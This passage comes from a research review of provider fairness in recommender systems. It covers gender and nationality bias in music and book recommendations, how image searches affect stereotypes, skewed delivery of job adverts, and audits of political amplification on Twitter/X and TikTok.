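Part of this gap exists because there are fewer women. In random lists, where 23 per cent of the artists were women, the first woman was 3.3 places down. The rest of the gap could arise because the system ranks women lower for everyone, or because it concentrates them in some listeners' lists. The position of the first man suggests that concentration plays a part. He was only 0.3 places down in the random lists but lower in the recommended ones, which could not happen if the system simply moved men up for everyone. Some listeners must be getting several women at the top. The average position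 of the first woman therefore partly reflects differences in taste between listeners, and overstates how far the system holds women back.

### A simulated remedy and what came of it

Ferraro and colleagues also interviewed nine artists, seven of them men. The artists mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all agreed that platforms should promote women's music. Some wanted women to get half of all recommendations, and one also wanted 20 to 30 per cent for local artists. They advised a gradual change so that listeners would not object. The interviewers raised gender themselves in follow-up questions, so it is unclear how much the artists would have stressed it unprompted.

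The team then simulated a remedy that moved every man down the list by a fixed number of places. In each of 20 rounds, simulated listeners played all ten recommended artists and the system learned from the result. Moving men down seven places brought the first man and the first woman to similar average positions. Women's share of recommendations rose to about 27 per cent, less than two points above their share of listening, and ranking accuracy fell by 4.9 per cent. Moving men down twenty places added more than six points but reduced accuracy by 15 per cent.

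As the rounds went on, the remedy had to move fewer artists because the recommender itself had begun to rank women higher. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that they "broke the feedback loop".

Two of them, Bauer and Ferraro, later reached a more cautious conclusion. Their 2023 paper, *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, compared other remedies, including moving the highest-ranked woman to first place and alternating women with men. These remedies raised women's exposure immediately, but it then stayed level for the rest of the 20 rounds. Bauer and Ferraro wrote that none of the strategies "can break the loop". This matters to a platform that hopes to use a remedy only temporarily, though neither team switched its remedy off to see whether the gains would last.

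Another possible weakness of the 2021 simulation was that its listeners played everything they were recommended. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024), in *It's Not You, It's Me*, tried four kinds of simulated listener over five rounds. The first played all ten recommended artists, and the second played each with a probability of one half. The third went down the list and could stop after any artist, and the fourth did the same but was 10 per cent more likely to play men. Women's exposure varied little with the kind of listener but a lot with the method of re-ranking.

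The paper's title therefore blames the system ("me") rather than the listener ("you"), but the simulated listeners could only choose from the recommended artists and never searched for anyone themselves. Even the biased listeners had only a mild bias. Real listeners who have strong preferences and can search for artists might have more influence.

An established method called FA\*IR was the least effective remedy, even with its target set at 50 per cent women. It changes a list only when women's share is so low that chance is unlikely to explain it. In a list of ten, tossing a coin for each place would produce three women or fewer about 17 per cent of the time, so a list with three women can pass. Moving one woman to first place raised women's overall exposure more than FA\*IR did.

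Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer also found that women's exposure was concentrated among a smaller fraction of artists than men's was. A higher share for women as a group may therefore mostly benefit a few stars. Such concentration is common in music recommendation. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model from the streaming service Deezer, applied to Spotify playlists, spread its recommendations very unevenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.87, though this figure doesn't separate women from men.

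Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer describe a 2020 field study on Spotify by Epps-Darling and colleagues, which linked a higher share of women's tracks in recommendations to a continuing rise in women's share of the music that users chose for themselves. If that link holds, real listeners can respond as the simulations assume. However, *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of listeners in Italy, warns that people may not fully notice gender disparities, and recommends that platforms run audits instead of relying on user feedback.

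### Local music against American music

In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 rounds of the feedback loop to see what happens to music from a listener's own country. They used data on about 12,000 Last.fm users and 100,000 tracks from 2018 and 2019, and followed the method that Mansoury and colleagues had applied to films. At the start, local music made up 18 per cent of an average user's listening.

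Local music made up about 18 per cent of the original listening but ended at about 11 per cent of the recommendations from NeuMF, a neural network, a relative drop of 39.7 per cent. American music's share was 17 per cent higher than in the original listening. MultiVAE, another neural network, cut the local share by 21.2 per cent, and BPR cut it by 6.6 per cent. Two other personalised algorithms, LightGCN and ItemKNN, left it almost unchanged.

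The less accurate an algorithm was in the first round, the more local music it later dropped. This held for all six methods tested, from a simple popularity list, which was the least accurate and cut the local share by 47.5 per cent, to ItemKNN, which was the most accurate. Six cases can't prove that inaccuracy caused the loss, but the pattern suggests that some of it comes from poor prediction and isn't necessary to please listeners.

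ItemKNN preserved the average share of local music, but it changed the mix of countries in individual users' listening more than any other personalised algorithm did. The average did not reflect these changes because some users gained local music while others lost it.

Lesota and colleagues name Finland as an example of a country whose listeners suffer most, but their figures show larger changes for Italian and Japanese users under every personalised algorithm. They had only 101 users in Japan. With NeuMF, local music's share of users' listening histories fell by 35 per cent in Finland, 57 per cent in Italy and 67 per cent in Japan, compared with 3 per cent in the United States.

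A small catalogue doesn't fully explain these differences. Canada, Australia, Norway and the Netherlands also supply few tracks, but the mix of countries in their users' listening changed relatively little. Earlier research suggests that people in these countries already played a lot of American music and little of their own. Tracks from countries other than the United States often replaced local ones. Lesota and colleagues warn that an artist's country is only a weak guide to the culture or language of a song.

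Books show a similar pattern. Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation*, looked at American authors on BookCrossing, which has members around the world. Six of nine personalised algorithms recommended American authors more often than users had read them, although they had no information about nationality. These six also favoured popular books, and American books were more popular on average, so Daniil and colleagues attribute the national bias to popularity bias.

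In music, popularity bias and country bias are less closely linked. The ItemKNN algorithm best preserved each user's mix of popular and obscure tracks but changed their mix of countries the most. A platform that corrects for popularity could therefore still recommend too little local music.

### What the recommended share should match

Whether any of these groups is under-recommended depends on the baseline. The next table compares women's share of recommendations with their share of the catalogue, their share of users' past choices, and 50%, roughly their share of the population. A minus sign means women's share of recommendations was below the baseline.

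| Recommender | Women's share | Against catalogue | Against past choices | Against population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm solo artists, ALS | 25.4% | +2 points | 0 | −25 points |
| Amazon, similar books | 36.5% | +6 points | −3 points | −14 points |
| GoodReads, similar users | 42.2% | +5 points | −3 points | −8 points |
| GoodReads, similar books | 49.1% | +11 points | +4 points | −1 point |

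All four recommenders over-recommend women relative to the catalogue baseline. They all under-recommend women relative to the population baseline, though the last recommender comes close to it. The results against the past-choices baseline are mixed, and the gaps are small.

Past choices are the natural baseline for asking whether a recommender adds to an existing inequality, provided that earlier recommendations did not shape those choices too much. The evidence that recommenders do so is fairly weak for women and stronger for local music. The catalogue is a better baseline for asking whether people who have already published a book or released a song get a proportionate chance, but it leaves out anyone whom a publisher or label turned away. The artist who argued that half of the world's population are women wanted a platform that helps to correct the inequality in the music industry. Measured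 against the population, the gap in music is very large, but most of it already existed in the catalogue and the listening data. None of the three baselines measures the quality of anyone's work.

The baselines for nationality are even further apart. Americans wrote 36 per cent of the books in the BookCrossing data and received 55.3 per cent of the ratings, while the site reported that about 20 per cent of its users were in the United States. A recommender that gave American authors half of its places would over-represent them relative to their share of books or the American share of users, but under-represent them relative to their share of ratings.

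Researchers can also change a baseline unintentionally. Before testing their algorithms, Daniil and colleagues followed a common practice and dropped books with fewer than five ratings, along with the least and most active users. This raised the American share of the books from 36 to 68.5 per cent. For GoodReads, the result depends on the averaging method. Books by women made up 48.2 per cent of all additions to shelves, but only 44.8 per cent of the average sampled user's record. The similar-users method therefore under-recommends them by six points against the first figure and by less than three against the second.

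## Does unequal exposure strengthen stereotypes?

A recommender that shows few women authors can change what users think about women or books only if they notice who is on the list and treat the list as evidence about the world. Researchers have tested this mostly with image search, where a picture makes a person's apparent gender obvious. They usually found small changes in belief, and they measured most of them within minutes. None of the experiments described here used a personalised feed.

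### Three problems with one name

Researchers use "stereotyping" for three problems. One is under-exposure, where the system rarely shows providers from some group and users may conclude that such providers are rare or not very good. For example, women appear low in music lists. Provider fairness addresses this problem directly.

Another is stereotyped portrayal, where the items themselves present a group in a clichéd way, through who appears in them or how. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) described a "sexy construction worker problem", in which many of the women in pictures of construction workers were sexualised caricatures. Provider fairness does little about this, because the provider of a picture is usually a photographer, a website or a stock agency. A search engine could give every agency its fair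 share of exposure and still show mostly male chief executives. Under-exposure and portrayal coincide only where the people shown are also the providers, as job candidates are on a recruitment site.

The system can also stereotype users by predicting what a woman wants from what women usually want. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) gives the example of career seekers who mostly get recommendations for jobs historically associated with their gender. This is a consumer fairness issue, but it can also harm providers.

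Warnings about provider fairness are mainly about under-exposure, while most of the evidence on belief comes from portrayal.

### What image searches do to beliefs

Kay and colleagues compared Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations with US employment statistics. They estimated that in an occupation where half the workers were women, about 45 per cent of the images would show women. They also found weaker evidence that the images exaggerated each occupation's existing gender imbalance.

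They then tested whether such images change beliefs. Participants estimated the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they saw a page of images with an altered gender balance and gave a new estimate straight away. With every quantity written as a proportion of women, the results fitted the equation

$$\text{new estimate}=0.07+0.80\times\text{old estimate}+0.07\times\text{share shown}$$

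Replacing a page of men with a page of women therefore raised the estimate by about seven percentage points. For a balanced occupation, Google's results showed only about five points too few women, so by this equation one search would lower a user's estimate by roughly a third of a point. The participants already had a fairly accurate idea of who does which job, so the images could not mislead them much.

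The effect was much larger when people knew nothing about the job. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 Americans image results for four obscure occupations, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Some pages had nine men for every woman and others had equal numbers. Participants thought a woman was more likely than a man to have the job 58 per cent of the time after seeing balanced pages, compared with 31 per cent after mostly male pages. When asked to hire either a man or a woman, they were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman after a balanced page than after a mostly male one.

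Most of the change in belief came from the balanced pages. Participants already assumed that a peruker was probably a man, and pages showing mostly men barely changed that assumption. In a second experiment, with 137 people, pages with 90 per cent men did strengthen it, but pages with 70 per cent women moved beliefs about three times as far in the other direction. A third experiment, with 128 people, confirmed the effect on hiring. Skewed pages may therefore preserve stereotypes more than they strengthen them.

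The effects in these experiments are probably larger than those in ordinary life. Participants had almost no other information to rely on, and in the first experiment each person saw both kinds of page, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) used more familiar occupations and real searches. Each of 423 Americans searched for 22 items. One group looked for pictures of occupations on Google Images, another looked for descriptions of them on Google News, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated occupations on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than either of the other groups' ratings. The pictures they found were 0.42 more gendered than the texts, so a large difference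 in material produced a small difference in belief. The difference in ratings was larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated at −0.32 and the image group at −0.62.

Three days later, only the image group still showed more bias than the control group on a test of unconscious associations. Guilbeault and colleagues treat the test's results as suggestive because psychologists dispute its reliability.

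A larger difficulty is that the experiment compared looking at Google's pictures with reading text or looking up fruit, not with looking at a more representative set of pictures. Averaged across 685 occupations, men made up about 57.5 per cent of the people in Google's images and 54 per cent of workers in the census. Some of the 0.06 may come from this gap, but pictures that matched the census would still show mostly women as nurses, and might strengthen the association just as much.

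Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) later studied the stereotype that working women are younger than working men. This stereotype has a clearer benchmark, because the US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women at work. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, they found that women looked younger than men in images from Google, Wikipedia and several other sources. In their experiment, 459 people searched for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things. People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man.

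That figure overstates the effect of the search, because participants picked the pictures themselves and may have picked ones that fitted what they already thought. Control participants, who had seen no pictures of occupations, also gave ages 2.15 years lower for occupations they considered female. After adjusting for differences between occupations and between participants, Guilbeault and colleagues found that the gap was 0.84 years wider in the image group. Their evidence on hiring is weaker. Control participants were the ones who preferred younger recruits for occupations associated with women, so the pictures can't have caused that preference.

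### From image search to recommendations

A recommender might affect beliefs less than an image search does. Someone who searches for "nurse" wants to see what nurses look like and may well treat the results as an answer. A listener who opens a music app is not trying to find out what musicians are like, and a reader may finish a recommended novel without learning anything about its author. Users may also see a personalised list as a reflection of their own taste.

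However, the experiments measured the effect of a single session, and many people use recommenders every day for years. Kay and colleagues point to cultivation theory, the idea from television research that long exposure gradually shapes viewers' beliefs about the world. If that applies to recommenders, small effects could add up. They could also level off once users have absorbed the pattern, and experiments that last a few minutes can't show which happens.

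The image studies deliberately excluded personalisation. Guilbeault and colleagues, for example, collected their images from fresh Google accounts so that browsing history would not affect the results. But a recommender skews each user's results differently, and someone who already listens almost entirely to men will probably get more men. An average across all users could hide a larger effect on these listeners, or the effect on them may be small because the recommendations are similar to what they already hear.

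One algorithm had a three-point gap for women authors on GoodReads. If the ratio from the image experiment held for books, which none of these studies tested, one list with that gap would lower a reader's estimate of women's share of authors by roughly 0.2 points. A much larger effect would have to come from repeated exposure, or from the imbalance already in the catalogue and in readers' choices.

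A direct test would randomly assign listeners to feeds with different shares of women artists for several months, and ask them before and after who makes music and who is good at it. The experiments above did not do this. The Spotify field study by Epps-Darling and colleagues came closer to real use, but it linked recommendations to what people played, and listeners can play more music by women without changing their beliefs about women artists.

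### Job adverts that reach mostly one sex

Advertising provides much stronger evidence that systems make assumptions about users. Social networks auction each advertising slot, but the highest bid does not always win, because the auction also factors in the advert's predicted relevance to the viewer. This prediction serves much the same purpose as a recommender's score.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought Facebook adverts for eleven kinds of job, all with the same budget, bidding strategy and target audience. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90 per cent men for lumber jobs, 85 per cent women for supermarket cashier jobs and 75 per cent Black for jobs at taxi companies. The adverts ran at the same time and competed for the same people, so rival advertisers can't explain the difference.

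The researchers also tested whether Facebook was simply reacting to who clicked. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98 per cent transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but a computer could still read the image. The adverts targeted all American users. The audience was about 60 per cent men for the invisible masculine pictures and about 45 per cent men for the feminine ones. Since the pictures looked identical to users, their responses could not explain the difference, so Facebook must have classified the images automatically and steered the adverts accordingly.

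Budget also affected who saw the adverts. The audience for identical adverts was more than 55 per cent men when the budget was very low and less than 45 per cent men when it was high, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women. A small employer with little to spend could therefore reach fewer women even if the platform made no prediction about the job.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether differences in qualifications between men and women could explain such results. It paired jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98 per cent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.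 In all nine trials on Facebook, the ad for the company with more women in the job reached a larger share of women. The skew shrank when the advertiser asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking applications, but it remained statistically significant in at least two of three trials for each job.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials found no significant skew, and the ninth found a barely significant skew in the opposite direction from the one expected. This evidence of fairness is limited because LinkedIn does not report the gender of an advert's audience. Imana and colleagues had to infer it from location, and in the trials they break down, they could not do so for 31 to 44 per cent of showings. The samples were also too small to rule out a modest skew. In one trial, women made up 49 per cent of the identifiable audience for Domino's and 54 per cent for Instacart,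 a gap that could be due to chance.

Regulators have since taken up the issue. Global Witness, a campaign group, ran test adverts in six countries, and KVIA, an American television station, reported that adverts for mechanic jobs went mostly to men and those for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. Dutch and French women's rights organisations then filed complaints. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The institute held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. It also said that the algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it, Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook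 enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The finding concerns who saw which advert, and the Global Witness tests did not measure whether anyone's beliefs about mechanics had changed.

The main harm falls on the job seeker, who misses an opening and has no way of knowing it. Ali and colleagues contrast this with newspapers, where a woman who wants to see adverts aimed at men can buy a paper that men read. On Facebook she can't easily find out which adverts she wasn't shown, and the employer may not know that the system excluded her.

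Unequal exposure also harms employers. A haulage firm that wants more women drivers may pay for a thousand showings of its advert, almost all of which go to men. An audit of total exposure would miss this loss because it doesn't record who saw the advert. If enough applications follow the same pattern, the workforce may stay divided by gender, and people would then see the stereotype confirmed at work. The Facebook and LinkedIn audits did not track who applied or was hired after the adverts were delivered.

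### Users pushed towards the average

Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, propose a way to measure how far a recommender treats individuals as typical. They describe each user by a mix of film genres, such as 40 per cent comedy and 10 per cent horror, and calculate how far that mix lies from the average user's. They do the same for the recommendations and compare the two:

$$\text{stereotyping}=1-\frac{\text{average distance between recommendations and their mean}}{\text{average distance between users' histories and their mean}}$$

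If the distance is 0.20 in the histories and 0.12 in the recommendations, the score is 0.40, so the system has removed 40 per cent of the variation between users. A score of zero means it has removed none, and a negative score means the recommendations differ more than the histories do. Ekstrand and Kluver found a similar loss of variation in readers' preferences for women authors.

Ahn and Lin tested five algorithms on 5,180 users of MovieLens. The simplest, which recommends what similar users liked, had the highest stereotyping score, and more complex methods generally scored lower. People with unusual tastes were stereotyped most, especially those who liked only a few genres. Older users got more stereotyped recommendations than younger ones from every algorithm, but whether women or men were stereotyped more depended on the algorithm. Giving under-represented users more weight in the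 training data reduced stereotyping.

Because the score is averaged over all users together, it can miss stereotyping by gender. A recommender that gave every man war films and every woman romances would move both groups away from the overall average, so it could get a negative score, as if it did not stereotype. Calculating the score separately for men and for women would reveal the problem, since there would be no variation left within each group. In either form, the score measures what the system recommends, not what users come to believe. It also measures how well the system treats its audience, so a platform could improve it without giving women directors any more exposure.

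### The objection that systems only mirror demand

A good deal of evidence supports the view that recommenders and search engines give people what they want, and that the stereotypes come from society. Kay and colleagues found that participants asked to choose a picture to illustrate an occupation tended to choose one showing the gender that dominates it, and rated pages of such pictures as better results. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched for the word "person" in the local language in 52 countries and found a higher share of men in the pictures from countries with more gender inequality. That pattern could arise without any contribution from the ranking algorithm if websites in those countries publish more pictures of men.

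But a system that mirrors demand can misrepresent reality. If users prefer pictures that fit the stereotype, a system that learns from their clicks will show a workforce more divided than the real one. For example, in the census years that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, women in sales were older than men. Google's images, which may have matched what publishers and audiences liked, showed the men as older.

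The objection has some force even for job adverts. Imana and colleagues ruled out qualifications as the explanation by pairing similar jobs, but they did not rule out differences in interest. Women may be more willing to click on an advert from Instacart than on one from Domino's, and Facebook may have learned this. Even then, Facebook would be applying an average for women to individuals, so a woman who would gladly have delivered pizza would be less likely to see the Domino's advert because of what other women clicked on.

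## Do recommenders favour some political speakers and news sources?

The argument that a system only mirrors demand comes up again in politics, where the providers are politicians, parties and news outlets competing for the same voters. Most of the audits of Twitter (now X) and TikTok described here found that the recommended feed favoured right-leaning speakers or content. The reason is less clear, but on X, part of the advantage seems to come from provocative posts and from the attention of the platform's owner.

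### Twitter's experiment in seven countries

The best evidence comes from an experiment at Twitter. When the company began to rank its home feed by predicted interest in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on a feed that showed posts and reposts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group of nearly two million daily users with a random 4 per cent who had the ranked feed.

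They measured amplification, which is how much further content reaches under the ranked feed than under the chronological one. Let *R* be the number of users in a group who saw at least one of a party's tweets on a given day, and *N* the size of the group. Leaving out a small correction for very low counts, the amplification ratio is

$$\text{amplification}=\left(\frac{R_{\text{ranked}}/N_{\text{ranked}}}{R_{\text{chronological}}/N_{\text{chronological}}}-1\right)\times 100\%$$

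At 0 per cent, users of both feeds are equally likely to see a tweet from the party, and at 100 per cent, users of the ranked feed are twice as likely to see one as users of the other feed. Unlike exposure, reach counts each user only once a day, however many of the party's tweets they see.

Huszár and colleagues applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, between April and August 2020. Ranking gave all the major parties more reach than a chronological feed did, partly because the ranked feed also contained tweets from accounts that users did not follow. But in six of the seven countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada it increased reach by 43 per cent for the Liberals and 167 per cent for the Conservatives, and in the United Kingdom by 112 per cent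 for Labour and 176 per cent for the Conservatives. The difference was statistically significant in every country except Germany.

Being in government does not explain the pattern, since the Conservatives governed in the United Kingdom but were in opposition in Canada. The algorithm did not favour extremists either. Far-right parties such as the AfD in Germany and VOX in Spain generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country.

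Because Twitter assigned users at random, differences between the two groups can't explain these results. The true effect of ranking may be larger, because people with a chronological feed still saw what users of the ranked feed chose to repost. But a chronological feed favours politicians who post often and already have many followers, so it isn't a neutral baseline. A party could have a high amplification ratio and still reach fewer people than its rival.

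### Parties and their individual members

When Huszár and colleagues calculated the ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant link with party. Some politicians had ratios of up to 400 per cent, while others reached fewer people than they would have in a chronological feed.

Both results can be true because politicians from one party often reach the same people, so two parties can gain different amounts of reach even when their politicians all gain equally. Suppose two parties have two politicians each. In the chronological feed, each politician reaches 1,000 users, with no overlap, so each party reaches 2,000. The ranked feed doubles every politician's reach to 2,000. In the first party, half of each politician's audience now also sees the other politician, so the party reaches 3,000 different people, a gain of 50 per cent. The second party's politicians still have separate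 audiences, so it reaches 4,000, a gain of 100 per cent.

The most widely seen politicians also have more influence on a party's figure, whereas the individual comparison gives a backbencher the same weight as a party leader. Because politicians vary so much, a modest advantage for one party would be hard to detect.

Which result matters more depends on who the provider is. The individual figures are more relevant to a legislator who wants to know whether joining the other party would bring more exposure. For a voter who worries that one party's message reaches more people, the party figures matter more, and they show an advantage for the right.

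For American news outlets, the differences between left and right were smaller and depended on who classified the outlets. Using one set of ratings, Huszár and colleagues found that ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With a second set, the main difference was the partisan left's relatively small gain of 10.5 per cent. Outlets within a category also varied. The first set placed both Vox and BuzzFeed on the left, but Vox gained 16 per cent and BuzzFeed lost 2 per cent.

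### X since the change of owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Outside researchers have no access to an experiment like Twitter's, so they mostly create test accounts and record what X shows them.

For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) set up two accounts that followed the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. For four weeks in January 2025, they saved the first 35 posts in each account's feed every half hour. For five parties, the table compares each party's share of what politicians posted with its share of the politicians' posts that appeared in X's default feed.

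| Party | Share of politicians' posts | Share of politicians' appearances in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| CDU (centre-right) | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% |

The comparison exaggerates the BSW's advantage. The test accounts followed 7 of the 13 BSW accounts in the study but only 8 of the 89 Green ones, and X shows people more posts from accounts they follow. This difference in follows can't explain the gap between the AfD and the SPD, because the test accounts followed about one in eight of each party's accounts.

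AfD posts also attracted more likes and reposts than other parties' posts, which accounts for some of their success. Prama and colleagues adjusted for these reactions and for whether the test accounts followed the author. Posts from the AfD, the BSW and the CSU, the CDU's conservative sister party in Bavaria, still appeared more often than expected, while those from the SPD and the Greens did not. The model explained only 7 per cent of the variation in how often posts appeared, and party accounted for about one percentage point of that. The audit also used just two nearly identical test accounts, so it shows little about what other Germans saw.

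The AfD's lead contrasts with the 2020 finding that ranking did not favour extreme parties. The algorithm may have changed since then, but the AfD had also become more popular on the platform. Musk began to support the party publicly on 20 December 2024, and reactions to AfD posts were about twice as frequent in January as in the month before his endorsement.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger audit that used AI agents instead of passive test accounts. It ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the American election, 5 November 2024. On each account, the language model GPT-4o played one of 14 invented people, such as a progressive or a committed conservative, and decided which posts to like and whom to follow. Each agent used both the recommended feed and the feed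 of accounts it followed.

Right-leaning posts made up about 18 per cent of the recommended feed and about 15 per cent of the other feed, a moderate difference in absolute terms but a relative increase of 23.3 per cent. The share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly between the feeds. In the recommended feed, agents with left-leaning personas got 22.3 per cent more right-leaning posts, whereas agents with right-leaning personas got 17.0 per cent fewer left-leaning posts. If the feed had simply given people more posts from their own side, the left-leaning agents would have got fewer right-leaning posts.

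These percentages are not comparable with those from 2020, because Morosini and colleagues measured the share of posts in a feed, whereas Huszár and colleagues counted the people a party reached. The agents were also new users with no history, and GPT-4o may not click as real people do. X has also kept changing the algorithm. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that the company updated its code in July 2026 to prioritise posts from people who follow each other.

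### TikTok during the 2024 election

TikTok has fewer politicians among its leading political accounts, especially on the right, and its main feed gives users less control over what they see next. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 week-long tests in New York, Texas and Georgia. On the first day, most of the test accounts played up to 400 videos favouring one party. For the next six days, they played whatever TikTok recommended.

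The Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts did from theirs. The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 per cent more content from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did, and most of that difference came from attacks on the accounts' own party. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 per cent of what Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8 per cent of what Republican accounts saw. Praise for the other party was about equally rare for both. These shares exclude politically neutral videos.

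The Democratic and Republican sides also had different kinds of providers. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), lists the largest channels on each side. The Democratic ones mostly belonged to politicians, talk shows and news organisations, while more of the Republican ones belonged to independent influencers. The typical Republican channel had more followers and likes, despite publishing fewer videos.

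Popularity alone does not seem to explain the skew. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of a recommender that uses only public measures such as likes, comments, views and followers, and the actual skew was considerably larger than these models predicted. The researchers could not tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the rest of the skew. The study uses equal results for the two kinds of account as its baseline, but if creators had made more attacks on Democrats than on Republicans, even an impartial recommender might have shown more attacks on Democrats.

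Recommenders don't always lean right. Ibrahim also led a 2023 audit whose title describes YouTube's algorithm as left-leaning in the United States.

### Provocation and the owner's attention

An algorithm can favour one side without any rule about politics if that side does more of what the algorithm rewards. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, tested this explanation with data that another team had collected from American Twitter users in February 2023, after Musk bought the company but before he renamed it X. The data contained each user's ranked and chronological feeds from the same moment. Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 left-leaning ones so that neither side would dominate.

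Right-leaning accounts again did better in the ranked feed, even among Democrats. The biggest individual winner was Musk, who appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 users and in the ranked feeds of 179. Several of the biggest losers were news organisations. The Associated Press appeared in 40 fewer users' ranked feeds than chronological feeds, the *New York Times* in 33 fewer and Reuters in 27 fewer.

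Efstratiou and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predicted which of 2,667 accounts gained exposure. Accounts gained more if they posted more "agitating" tweets, which stir up conflict, or if Musk had replied to them or reposted them. Accounts lost exposure if they posted more about politics in general, linked more to other sites, or had the official verification label of a business or government. After adjustment for these characteristics, leaning right made no difference to exposure.

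This supports the view that the algorithm promoted accounts more for their behaviour than for right-wing opinions, but it does not rule out political bias. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure compared with neutral ones after the same adjustments, so part of the gap between left and right remained. The study also can't establish causes, because Musk may have replied to some accounts because the algorithm was already showing them to many people, including him.

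Agitation and the owner's attention are also different kinds of explanation, because an account can choose how provocative to be but cannot choose to have Musk reply to it. On average, 30 per cent of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, compared with 22 per cent for a left-leaning one. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as chance would predict. If his attention increased an account's reach, his political preferences influenced who was heard, even if the code treated both sides alike. Adjusting for his attention therefore removes part of what many people would call political bias.

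### Is it unfair to follow engagement?

Platforms often defend their rankings by saying that they reflect engagement (likes, replies, reposts and other reactions). A feed that follows engagement is fair almost by definition if fair exposure means matching users' past choices. But if exposure should be proportional to merit, the feed is fair only if engagement measures merit well, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

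Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes a study which found that X promoted posts at odds with users' own values, possibly because users replied to argue with them. The effect was stronger for left-leaning users. The study covered 715 American users (24matins, *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère*, 2026). An angry reply to a politician may therefore give that politician more exposure, even though its writer wanted the opposite. This can't fully explain the results of Morosini and colleagues, because their agents never replied to anything, but other people's arguments could have made the same posts popular enough to reach the agents.

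The platform also has to decide how much each type of reaction counts, because engagement has no natural unit. Suppose one politician's post gets 100 likes and 10 comments, and a rival's gets 50 likes and 30 comments. If a comment counts as much as ten likes, the rival's post scores higher, by 350 points to 200. If a comment counts as much as two likes, the first politician's post scores higher, by 120 to 110. Users behaved the same way in both cases, so the platform's choice of weights determines which politician gets more exposure.

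Engagement also depends partly on earlier exposure, so a feedback loop like those in the film and shopping simulations can increase an early advantage.

On the other hand, a preference for provocation is less like discrimination than a gender bias is, because a politician can change tone but a woman musician can't avoid the bias by making different music. It can still be unfair to providers whose work depends on not being provocative. A news agency that became provocative to regain its reach would lose much of what makes it useful. The case for calling the bias unfair is strongest when users wouldn't choose the posts they react to, and in the study that collected the Twitter data, people did not necessarily prefer what the algorithm promoted.

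News organisations can also lose exposure when a platform decides to show less news. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) cites two studies showing that changes to Facebook's algorithm between 2021 and 2024 made news less visible. An audit that compares left-wing with right-wing outlets could miss this drop, because both may lose exposure equally.

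### The case for guaranteed reach

Audits that compare left and right also leave out most citizens, whose posts hardly anyone sees. In *Democracy Needs Reach*, Brown (2026) argues that this unequal reach is wrong in itself, whichever side benefits.

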